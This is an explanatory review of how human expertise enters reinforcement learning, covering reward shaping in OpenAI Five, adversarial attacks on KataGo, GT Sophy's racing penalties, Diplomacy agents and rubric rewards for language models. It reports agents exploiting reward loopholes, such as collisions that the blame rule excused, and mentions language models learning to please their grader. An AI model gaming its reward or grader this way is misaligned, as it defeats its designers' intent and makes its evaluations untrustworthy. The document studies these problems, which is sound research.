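The penalty for killing an enemy hero corrects for double counting, because a kill also brings gold and experience, which are already rewarded. If a kill brings 300 gold, the agent gains 1.8 points for the gold alone, and the penalty reduces this to 1.2.

A barracks starts out worth more than a win, but every reward except the one for winning shrinks by 40% for each ten minutes of play. After forty minutes, a barracks is worth only 0.78 points, while a win is still worth 5. OpenAI also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so the two sides couldn't both increase their rewards by trading the same gains back and forth. This avoids the problem with the flat castle bonus in Generals.io, although it doesn't guarantee that the best play stays the same.

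OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, in April 2019, after ten months of training. It still relied on scripts to control the courier and select which items the heroes bought.

OpenAI tested the value of shaping only in a simpler version of the game, with one hero on each side. In 2018 it reported that an agent rewarded only for winning learned about ten times more slowly than one with shaped rewards and reached the level of semi-professionals, below OpenAI's best bot. This was a single run, and it doesn't show which hand-written rewards mattered.

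At least one reward based on human strategy turned out to be unnecessary. OpenAI had rewarded its early agents for "creep blocking", which means walking in front of one's own soldiers to slow them down. A team member then left an agent training on a two-against-two game while he was on holiday, and it learned to creep block without that reward.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go

KataGo, a free Go program, learns through self-play much like AlphaGo Zero, but adds back some human knowledge of the game. One of its inputs marks stones that an opponent can capture in a ladder, a pattern AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn. David Wu, who developed KataGo, found that it needed about 1.55 times as much computation to reach the same strength without its Go-specific inputs. Go programs that learn without human games can still lose to human players.

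Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained agents, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It started against early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones as it won.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It placed a few scattered stones in KataGo's territory and led KataGo to end the game before removing them. Under the rules KataGo had trained with, leaving the stones there meant losing the territory. The team added a rule that stopped KataGo from ending the game too early, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

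A second adversary found a deeper flaw. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the last move. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used enough search to be far stronger than any human. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour even on an expensive home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. The adversary otherwise plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs.

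Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the method against several other strong programs.

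KataGo's failure doesn't show that human games would have prevented the problem. People had played against KataGo for about three years without apparently noticing the flaw. Another learning program found it, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's training, which fits Sutton's view. But amateurs can easily handle the positions that defeat KataGo, so self-play had failed to teach it something that people learn from much less practice. A program that plays only copies of itself may seldom meet a position that neither copy tends to create.

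To fix this, Wu chose some of those positions himself. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's training games started with the circular attack already under way. Like starting a squad beside the defender, this changes what the agent practises but not its reward. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023 that used only a modest amount of search. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network with more search.

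Later repairs also failed. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new adversary won 65% of games against KataGo's network from December 2023. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack and another to KataGo's training. A different adversary, which used a larger, more oblong ring of stones, then won 56% of its games against the network from May 2024, even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

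So each repair taught KataGo to handle the rings it had practised, but not rings in general. The attacks have become harder to find and win less often, and Wang and colleagues think much more training of this kind might make them impractical. A designer who chooses starting positions to fix a weakness should therefore test the agent against a newly trained adversary, because beating the old one is only weak evidence that the weakness is gone.

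### Stratego on a small budget

Hidden information once seemed another reason to rely on human know-how. In Stratego, two players try to capture each other's flag using pieces they have arranged in secret, so bluffing matters. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the number of possible game states at about $10^{535}$.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind agent that learned through self-play without human games. It reached third place on Gravon, an online Stratego platform. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, wrote that before DeepNash he had never seen a program come close to beating an experienced human player.

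In November 2025, Samuel Sokota and colleagues went further with Ataraxos, an agent that also learned through self-play and added search during the game. It won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history. Its makers say training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier efforts on games of this importance had cost millions. Straka and colleagues trained their Generals.io agent for a week on four GPUs, which is another sign that superhuman play without human examples no longer needs a large company's budget.

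These results support Sutton's prediction about cost, but cheaper chips aren't the only cause. Both teams also invented better training methods and wrote very fast simulators, which Brooks would point out took human ingenuity too. This work differs from the advice in a build order because other researchers can reuse much of it in games its inventors have never played.

### When a designer can leave the advice out

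Every game in which agents have become superhuman without human advice has an exact simulator. A game of Go on a computer is a real game of Go, so nothing the agent learns depends on a designer's guess about the world. A simulated battle does depend on such guesses. If the designer got the casualty rule wrong, an agent not given military doctrine will learn to exploit the error, and more computation will help it exploit the error more thoroughly.

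The exact rules don't have to be built into the agent. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead of calculating them from the rules, and it matched AlphaZero at Go and chess. But it still learned from games that followed the true rules.

Self-play needs a way to tell good play from bad, and Go provides one, since every game ends with a clear winner. A drive through a city has no such simple score, because people also care about comfort, speed and the risk to others. Designers therefore need human judgement to define the reward for driving.

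The designer also needs enough computation to make up for the missing advice. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training. An army that ran one exercise a day, which would be a fast pace, would need more than 13,000 years to get as much practice. StarCraft and Dota have exact rules and clear winners, but winning takes so many coordinated actions that DeepMind and OpenAI still found human help worthwhile in 2019. A simple test of whether computation can replace the advice is to train one agent with it and one without it, and see whether the gap in performance shrinks as training continues.

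KataGo met all three conditions and still had a blind spot. An agent that meets them is likely to become strong without advice, but it can still have serious weaknesses.

Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, objects that Sutton took his examples from closed tasks such as games and speech recognition. He contrasts these with Apollo 13, where engineers had to improvise an air filter while the crew ran short of breathable air, a problem nobody could have practised a million times. Marcus also used mistakes by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to argue that computation alone fails in open-ended tasks. Later models easily answer the kinds of questions GPT-2 got wrong, which weakens this evidence. But they learned from vast amounts of human writing, so their success doesn't show that an agent can do without human knowledge.

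Sutton himself now stresses the limits of simulation. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he and his former student argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so agents must keep learning from their own experience after training. In *Game over for pure LLMs*, a post from September 2025, Marcus writes that he and Sutton agree about the weaknesses of language models but disagree about how to fix them, with Sutton putting more weight on reinforcement learning and Marcus wanting more built-in structure.

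Self-play is also less dependable when an agent needs human partners, as in the negotiation game Diplomacy, because copies of one agent can settle on habits that people don't share.

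## When must an agent keep to human conventions?

An agent that plays differently from people can still do well in a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, because some policy guarantees at least an even result on average against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who picks each sign at random a third of the time breaks even on average, however well the opponent plays. Self-play can approach such a policy without any knowledge of people. The Generals.io agent of 2026 reached the top of a human ranking this way.

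An agent that learns to cooperate by training with copies of itself is not guaranteed to cooperate well with people. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they crash. The copies choose sides at random at first. If they happen to keep left 55% of the time, keeping left works 55% of the time and keeping right only 45%, so training makes left more common until every copy keeps left. The agent then never crashes in training, but it would crash in a country where people keep right. More training with copies can't fix this, because the agent never meets a driver who keeps right.

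Keeping left on the road is a convention, a shared habit that is useful because other people follow it. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) give language as the clearest example, since agents that invent their own way of communicating will almost certainly not arrive at English.

People may also want a convention for its own sake, as when an army needs a simulated enemy that follows doctrine. Both reasons apply in motor racing, where drivers at 300 km/h rely on one another to behave predictably and judges punish those who don't.

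### Fast laps and good manners

Gran Turismo Sport is a realistic racing game for the PlayStation 4. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), an agent that Sony AI trained to race against people on three tracks. Ten times a second, it chooses how far to turn the wheel and how hard to accelerate or brake.

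An agent racing alone doesn't have to meet other drivers' expectations. In July 2021, GT Sophy beat a top driver's best lap on each of the three tracks, by 1.5, 0.2 and 1.8 seconds. It had learned without human examples, and it took some corners in a way the experts hadn't considered. Igor Fraga, a past winner of the game's Nations Cup, said drivers had never realised such a line was possible.

Racing against other cars took a longer list of rewards, which the team added together with hand-tuned weights.

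| Part of the reward | How the program calculates it |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line, or nothing while the car is off the course |
| Leaving the track | A penalty equal to the time off course multiplied by the speed squared (on the Sarthe track, by the speed) |
| Hitting a wall | A penalty equal to the time in contact multiplied by the speed squared |
| Sliding tyres | A penalty when the tyres slip away from the direction they point in (not on Sarthe) |
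| Passing | Metres gained on each rival, minus metres lost, while the rival is at most 40 metres ahead or 20 behind |
| Any collision | A fixed penalty for contact with another car, whoever caused it |
| Running into a car ahead | A penalty that grows with the square of the difference in speed |
| Unsporting collision (Sarthe only) | A fixed penalty for ramming or sideswiping a car on a straight, or for contact in a bend unless a rival hit the agent from behind |

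The penalty for leaving the track improved lap times and kept the agent within the boundaries more often. When the team removed it in solo tests on the Maggiore track, the average lap time rose from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds, and the share of laps within the boundaries fell from 98% to 90%.

Without the passing reward, an agent behind a fast car learned to follow it, because it could earn reward for progress without risking a crash. The passing reward also counts lost ground against the agent, so it can't gain by passing a car, dropping back and passing again. Gains and losses cancel, as in potential-based shaping, but only approximately, because discounting makes ten metres lost ten seconds after a pass count as only 3.5 metres. Wurman and colleagues noticed that GT Sophy overtakes at the first opportunity on a straight and sometimes leaves its rival enough room to pass it back, a weakness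 to which the discounting may have contributed.

### The trouble with assigning blame

Racing rules allow a little accidental contact. When cars collide, officials called stewards decide who deserves a penalty, if anyone. They consider the context, including the contact's immediate effect on each car. The game signals to the agent that cars have touched, but not who was at fault.

The team tried several ways of working out blame from the situation and penalising the agent accordingly. As they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers found the agents much too aggressive. A likely reason is that when a rule excuses some collisions, the agent gets no penalty for causing them. An agent with thousands of hours of practice can find contact that the rule excuses but a steward wouldn't.

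For the final races, the team therefore penalised every collision, with extra penalties for the kinds that stewards would probably punish. Penalising every collision reflects racing etiquette less accurately, since the agent loses points even when another car hits it, but it leaves fewer loopholes. On Sarthe, raising the penalty for all collisions made the agent very timid, so the team added the narrower penalty for unsporting ones.

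The team also used human judgement after training. It saved thousands of versions of the agent and used automatic tests to select the most promising. A committee then studied these versions' results and videos, and test drivers raced against the finalists. The drivers could use their tacit knowledge of good manners, which the reward function couldn't draw on.

### Opponents who brake early

Racing only against copies of itself prepared GT Sophy poorly for racing against people. A person may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would. An agent that has raced only against its own copies hasn't learned to allow for this, so it hits the car ahead and is penalized, even though the other driver made the mistake by braking early. Wurman and colleagues point out that this doesn't happen in chess or Go, where an opponent's poor move never harms the player.

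GT Sophy trained against a mixture of agents from earlier experiments and the game's slower built-in drivers. An agent that trained only against the built-in drivers became too aggressive, and one that trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive.

Some skills also depend on what a rival does. A car close behind another meets less air resistance, so on a long straight it can gain speed in this slipstream and pull out to pass. The chance to do this may come a few times in a race or never. If rivals in training always keep to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a person can block it by driving on the left.

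The GT Sophy team asked a retired Gran Turismo competitor which situations tended to decide races on each track, then started practice runs in many variations of them. On Sarthe, the situations were the slipstream pass, the start with eight cars, and the final chicane (a tight sequence of bends) in light traffic. In the slipstream runs, for example, a simple script could keep the opponent on the left. GT Sophy practised these situations throughout training, alongside ordinary racing with up to seven opponents nearby.

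The ablations suggest that the passing reward mattered more than the slipstream practice. In races between two teams of four agents, where 19.5 points would be an even split, the full version averaged 19.7 points, compared with 18.6 without the slipstream practice and 14.9 without the passing reward. When the researchers removed parts of the collision penalties in other tests, the agents became more aggressive, and stewards and test drivers judged them much too unsporting. All these races were against other versions of GT Sophy, so the scores don't measure how much each component helped against people.

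### The two contests of 2021

On 2 July 2021, four GT Sophy cars raced four of the world's best players, all based in Japan, once on each track. The winner of a race earned 10 points and the last car 1, with double points on Sarthe. The human players won 86–70.

The team then enlarged the network, improved the training and the mixture of opponents, and made small changes to the agent's inputs and rewards. In the rematch on 21 October, GT Sophy won 104–52 and took the first two places in every race. Because the team changed so much at once, we can't tell from the two scores which change made the difference. Each contest also had only three races, so luck could have had a large effect on the scores.

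The October victory also doesn't show that GT Sophy had mastered racing etiquette. On Sarthe, it received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings. GT Sophy's developers had prepared a separate version of the agent for the crowded start, which drove the first 2,100 metres before a more competitive version took over. The leading GT Sophy car still collided with a human driver in the first chicane and fell to last place, but it was fast enough to recover and win the race.

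### Measuring sportsmanship since GT Sophy

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used language models to write rewards for Gran Turismo 7 from a single instruction: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They ran the system ten times, with a person commenting on the best agent after each round of training. All ten runs ended with an agent that met their standard of sportsmanship. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of ten runs did.

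That standard used two proxies, the time an agent spent touching other cars and the time it spent off the course. An agent passed if it did no worse than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. A car can force another off the road without touching it, so a low contact time doesn't guarantee good sportsmanship. The test races were also against the game's computer-controlled drivers, which may not react as people would. The comments came from one member of the team, so the agents learned that person's idea of sportsmanship.

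People don't fully agree about what good racing looks like. Ma and colleagues gave ten people who knew the game the same instruction for comparing pairs of drives, and any two of them agreed 78.5% of the time. A model that could interpret images and driving data agreed with them 74.1% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. If people disagree on about one pair in five, no single reward can satisfy all of them. Some of this disagreement may be about how to weigh speed against manners, since the instruction asked for both.

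Agents still seem to learn speed more easily than racing etiquette. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) describes an agent that relies on camera images. On the Sarthe track, it outperformed most of a human champion's recorded races but spent more time in contact with other cars than the champion did.

*Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (2025) argues that research on autonomous racing has largely overlooked sportsmanship. It proposes building sporting rules, such as the ban on cutting in to make a follower brake or crash, into the program that plans the car's path. This suits rules that can be stated exactly, but assigning blame remains difficult, which is why the GT Sophy team's early penalties failed.

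### DORA's private conventions

In Diplomacy, a board game about European powers, players need one another's help even though only one can win outright. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and a player needs 18 to win. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A single unit usually can't dislodge another, so an attacker needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. Support counts only if the supporting order specifies the attacker's exact move.

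Two players can therefore both see that a third is the right target and still fail, because each expects the other to lead the attack. In "no-press" Diplomacy they can't talk, so they have to guess each other's plans from earlier moves. The attack would work with either player leading if both expected it, as on the narrow road.

The same research group at Meta had earlier trained an agent called DORA through self-play, without human games or reward shaping (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021, *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*). They first tested it on a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, on the full map. DORA averaged 78% of the points over 26 games against top players, after an adjustment for luck.

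The group tested one agent against six copies of another in seven-player games. The opponent SearchBot plans its moves with networks trained on human games. If all seven players were equally good, each would average 14.3% of the points.

| One copy of | Six copies of | Average score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
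| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

SearchBot did far worse among six DORAs than DORA did among six SearchBots, which suggests that DORA's low score was not simply due to weak play. The matches between the two runs of DORA are better evidence for private conventions. The runs used the same method with different random numbers, yet each agent did badly when it played among agents from the other run.

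SearchBot scored 49.4% against six copies of DipNet, so playing alike can't be the whole reason six copies of one agent might beat an outsider. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained DipNet to imitate play from more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot also learned from people, so it could do well among players who shared its conventions.

### Staying close to human play

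Starting from human games isn't enough to keep an agent's play human. Paquette and colleagues started their network from human games, then improved it through self-play. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, this made it stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated people. In Bakhtin and colleagues' own tests, an agent that began by imitating people became worse at predicting human moves as self-play continued.

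Their remedy was to penalise the drift throughout training. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $u(\pi)$ its expected payoff, and $\tau$ a model that predicts how likely people are to choose each action. The agent maximises

$u(\pi) - \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \parallel \tau), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \parallel \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the agent chooses each action as often as people do, and it grows as the agent favours actions that people rarely choose. The weight $\lambda$ sets the price of being unusual. If the other players' behaviour stays fixed and each action $a$ has an expected payoff $Q(a)$, the best policy is

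$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$

Suppose that in a certain position, people support a neighbour 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time. Supporting has an expected payoff of 0.30 and attacking 0.40, where a win is worth 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the odds of attacking are $\frac{0.1}{0.9}e^{1} \approx 0.30$, so the agent attacks 23% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the odds are $\frac{0.1}{0.9}e^{10} \approx 2{,}447$, so it almost always attacks.

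| How often the agent attacks | Expected payoff | Divergence | Objective with $\lambda = 0.1$ | Objective with $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as people do | 0.310 | 0 | 0.310 | 0.310 |
| 23% | 0.323 | 0.073 | 0.316 | 0.322 |
| Always | 0.400 | 2.303 | 0.170 | 0.377 |

More generally, the agent prefers the rarer action, which would surprise the other players, only if its payoff is higher by more than $\lambda\log(0.9/0.1)$. That is 0.22 for the larger weight and 0.022 for the smaller one.

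Diplodocus, the agent that Bakhtin and colleagues built this way, gives more weight to human play when predicting other players than when choosing its own moves. It models the others as a mixture of types, some who play much as the human model predicts and others who mainly pursue their own payoff. For its own moves, the weight is only 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it is 0.01. This leaves it nearly free to choose the best reply to the roughly human behaviour it predicts. DeepMind had also kept AlphaStar close to human games, but mainly to help it explore, whereas Diplodocus needs human games to predict the people it plays with.

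### What the tournament showed

The team tested four agents in 200 games of no-press Diplomacy, each with one agent and six people. The 62 participants ranged from beginners to experts. They knew that every game included an agent but not which player it was. Diplodocus-High was trained with weights that kept it closer to human play than Diplodocus-Low. BRBot learned the best response to a fixed model that imitated human play.

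| Player | Games | Average score | Standard error | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 4 points | 1 |
| Best-ranked person | 13 | 25% | 6 points | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 4 points | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 4 points | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 3 points | 32 |

The ranks cover the 43 participants who played at least five games. Diplodocus-High leads DORA by 14 points, almost three times the standard error of the gap, so the advantage of learning from human play is fairly secure. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Diplodocus-High's lead over the best-ranked person is well within the margin of error.

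The tournament provides less evidence about the penalty itself. BRBot also used a model of people, and it finished only four points behind Diplodocus-High, with a standard error of nearly six. The gap was much clearer in games between programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29% and BRBot scored 18%. But five of the eight opposing programs chose their moves with the same planning method as Diplodocus, which probably favoured Diplodocus.

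Three expert players also judged games from the tournament without knowing which agent had played. They all picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. In their comments, DORA seems unfamiliar with human conventions. It picked fights with several neighbours at once and attacked its only ally. One expert noted that it failed to allow for vindictiveness, which is common among people even though it may be poor play.

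Later in 2022, Meta extended the approach to the full game, in which players negotiate in conversation. The new agent, Cicero, combined a language model with planning tied to human play. In an online league, it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

### What the agent inherits

Tying an agent to human play can keep it from finding better moves. Suppose people choose one action a million times less often than the usual action. With a weight of 0.1, the agent would prefer the rare action only if it were better by more than $0.1\log(10^6) \approx 1.38$, which is more than the value of winning the game. If people never choose an action, the formula gives it a probability of zero at any weight.

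Diplodocus mostly avoids this in its own choices, since with a weight of 0.0001 the same action needs an advantage of only 0.0014. Human habits still influence it in other ways. It considers at most 30 likely actions for each player per turn, and the network that suggests them was trained on games between players tied to human play. An excellent move that depends on everyone playing in an unfamiliar style may therefore never appear on the list. Diplodocus also learned from those games how good each position is.

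The experts' comments give mixed evidence on whether tying an agent more closely to human play makes it more conventional. One called Diplodocus-High, the more closely tied agent, practical and "boring", and thought its tactics sometimes fell below human standards. Another said that Diplodocus-Low made moves that nobody would expect from a person and that were stronger than a person's. These two comments are consistent with this effect, but a third expert considered Diplodocus-Low very weak, and each expert had seen a different set of games.

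Designers can limit what an agent loses by following human conventions if they apply those conventions only where its actions affect other people. GT Sophy is penalised for collisions with rivals but is free to choose its line through an empty corner. If the team had penalised every difference from human driving, GT Sophy might not have found the lines that surprised Fraga. The penalty in Diplodocus applies to a player's complete set of orders, so it discourages unusual solo manoeuvres as well as unusual signals to allies. The two are harder to separate in Diplomacy because neighbours can infer something from almost any move.

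The choice of human data matters too. The tournament's players came from Diplomacy mailing lists and a popular website, and a club that meets in person may have other habits. Suppose 80% of the recorded drivers on narrow roads come from countries where people keep right, and the rest from countries where they keep left. An agent tied to the average will keep right everywhere and crash in countries where people keep left. Telling the agent which country it is in will help, but adding more data with the same mixture won't.

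Some researchers hope to train agents without any human data. One method, called other-play, trains an agent with partners for whom interchangeable options, such as left and right, are swapped, so that it can't rely on an arbitrary choice between them. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that such methods had some success in simplified settings but hadn't been shown to compete with people in large cooperative games. Other-play works best when one option stands out to everybody. On the narrow road neither side stands out, so the agent can only guess and will crash half the time until it learns which side people use.

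## How is expert judgement turned into rewards for language models?

A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, so it picks up many human conventions before any trial and error begins. Reinforcement learning can then improve the model's answers, but it requires a reward. In mathematics and programming, a computer can calculate the reward by comparing the final answer with the correct one or by running tests on the code. Nobody can write such a check for medical advice or a legal opinion, because many different answers are good and a fluent answer can still be dangerous.

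One way to produce a reward is to have people choose between pairs of answers and train a second model to predict their choices. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models need many comparisons and tend to pick up superficial features, such as length. Experts can instead state their standards explicitly in a rubric. Another language model, the grader, checks an answer against each criterion, and the combined score becomes the reward.

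### From criteria to a training signal

Suppose a user has had chest pain for an hour and asks a language model whether to wait until morning. A doctor writes three criteria for judging the answer and gives each a weight. A grader then decides which criteria the answer meets.

| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +5 | Yes |
| Explains why waiting is dangerous | +3 | No |
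| Recommends a prescription drug without asking about other medicines | −4 | Yes |

The answer earns 5 − 4 = 1 point. The most it could have earned is 5 + 3 = 8, so its reward is 1/8. In general, if $w_i$ is the weight of a criterion and $s_i$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$

and negative totals count as 0. Other teams combine the weights differently. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that also gives credit for each fault an answer avoids, under which the same answer scores 5/12.

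The choice matters less than it seems, because GRPO, a common training algorithm, only compares answers to the same question. The model writes a group of answers, and an answer with reward $r_i$ gets the value

$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$

Training makes answers with a positive value more likely and the others less likely. If four answers to the chest-pain question score 1, 5/8, 1/8 and 0, their values are 1.41, 0.47, −0.78 and −1.09. The answer that scores 1/8 becomes less likely even though its reward is positive. The formula that credits avoided faults gives the same four values. The two formulas differ only when an answer's total is negative. An answer that only recommends the drug scores 0 under the first formula, the same as a blank page, so training does not favour the blank page over it.

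If every answer in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that question. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate that if a model has a 10% chance of success on a yes-or-no reward, all eight answers will fail in 43% of groups. Their team at Vanguard, an investment company, was training a model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into four criteria and, before any training, compared the grader's scores with the experts' grades.

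They then combined the rubric with an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer. This reward distinguished between answers in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a yes-or-no reward, and improved a standard measure of search success by up to 6%. Some of that gain probably comes from the finer scores rather than the experts' knowledge.

### How physicians wrote HealthBench

The best-known collection of expert criteria is HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI released in May 2025. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 conversations and their rubrics. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) reports 48,562 criteria. Physicians wrote most of these to fit just one conversation each, and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. OpenAI also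 selected 34 criteria for especially important behaviour, such as recognising an emergency, and used each one only in conversations where several physicians agreed that it applied.

Physicians don't always agree on whether an answer meets a criterion. When OpenAI compared its grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians on the 34 shared criteria, the grader agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. Mahmoud and colleagues later compared three newer models with human experts using the F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and misses and is 100 for perfect agreement. The models scored about 80, which the team says is within the range of agreement between people on HealthBench.

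HealthBench also includes example answers written by physicians. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) found that these answers don't score highly on HealthBench's own rubrics. Busy doctors may have written short or careless answers. A physician listing everything a good answer could contain may also ask for more than a good doctor would tell a patient.

### Training results from *Rubrics as Rewards*

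Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. They compared rubrics with simpler sources of reward.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers, without any reward | 20.4% |
| The grader's overall mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| An overall mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
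| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Most of the improvement over a simple mark came from giving the grader a reference answer, and physicians' rubrics added about three more points. Model-written rubrics did 1.1 points better than the physicians', a difference too small to mean much. In another of the team's comparisons, rubrics that the same model wrote from reference answers led to a score of 37.2%. Expert knowledge could also enter the model-written rubrics through the reference answers, and their score fell by four points without those answers.

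The weights made little difference. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the criteria about common mistakes left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at predicting which mistakes the criteria should cover.

GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both in training and in the main test, so part of the gain may come from learning to write answers that this grader scores highly. A multiple-choice science test avoids this problem because each question has a correct option, and on that test, training on rubrics improved scores by up to 7% relative to training on a simple mark.

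### Can a model write the rubric instead?

Grading is cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that the grader cost about $12 in a short training run on expert criteria. The experts' time is the expensive part, and *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) calls their rubrics the bottleneck.

Model-written rubrics can be much worse than human-written ones. In a test for *RubricBench* (2026), people correctly chose the better of two answers 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with model-written ones. A language model doing the same task was right 83% and 54% of the time, so with model-written rubrics it did little better than chance. Tkachenko and colleagues note that the benchmark deliberately contains difficult pairs, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary ones.

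Tkachenko and colleagues at Handshake AI, a vendor of training data, developed a more careful procedure. A model drafts five rubrics, and the program keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. The model then writes deliberately bad answers that the rubric might miss and adds criteria that cover their flaws.

The team used each finished rubric to rank eight new answers and compared the ranking with one produced using an expert's rubric. The average correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.39 for the best rival method, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing how closely two experts' rubrics would agree, a comparison that the review of legal grading recommends. Training with the new rubrics raised the HealthBench score by about three points more than training with the rival's did, but the team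 didn't train a third model on physicians' rubrics.

The gap also depends on the subject. On three sets of financial questions, *FinAutoRubric* (2026) matched 41% to 81% of expert criteria, including the expected figures. The experts' rubrics for the set with the lowest match list many facts beyond what was asked, so some of the mismatches may come from flaws in the experts' rubrics. In creative writing, *Writer-R1* (2026) found that answers revised with a small model's criteria scored as well as or slightly better than those revised with human-curated criteria. Medical criteria seem harder to generate. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that models capture some of a rubric's general intent but miss the detailed clinical requirements.

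### Workplaces built for training agents

Professionals now also build environments in which a language model acts as an agent. Mehta and colleagues describe CoreCraft, a simulated company made by Surge AI, which sells training data. The agent handles customer-support tasks by searching company records and using other software tools. In one task, it must find orders from the firm "Vortex Labs", which the database lists as "VortexLabs". A weak agent accepts the empty search result, while a better one tries another spelling.

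The experts supply the criteria for success, and GPT-5-mini checks each one. An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion, so an agent that meets each of 20 criteria 95% of the time, independently of the others, passes only 36% of tasks. The strongest model on CoreCraft passed 30.8%. Rewarding criteria individually can give an agent partial credit long before it passes a whole task.

Mehta and colleagues explain their quality checks most fully for a related collection of written tasks. One expert writes the task, a reference answer and the rubric, a second reviews them independently, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements. To test each criterion, the first expert grades an answer by hand and checks that the grader agrees. They then edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the grader's verdict changes too. One criterion said that a poem should avoid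 alliteration, and the grader flagged "his heart". The expert had to explain that alliteration means repeating the consonant sounds at the start of stressed syllables.

After one pass of training on the CoreCraft tasks, GLM 4.6, a large open model, passed 36.8% of tasks it hadn't seen, up from 25.4%. It also improved on two outside tests, from 68.7% to 76.1% on retail customer service and from 18.8% to 25.6% on varied tool use. The outside tests are better evidence because Surge AI doesn't control how they are scored. But they don't show that the experts' criteria caused the improvement, since practice with realistic tools might have helped even with a cruder reward. To find out, the team would have to train a second agent in the same simulated company using model-written criteria.

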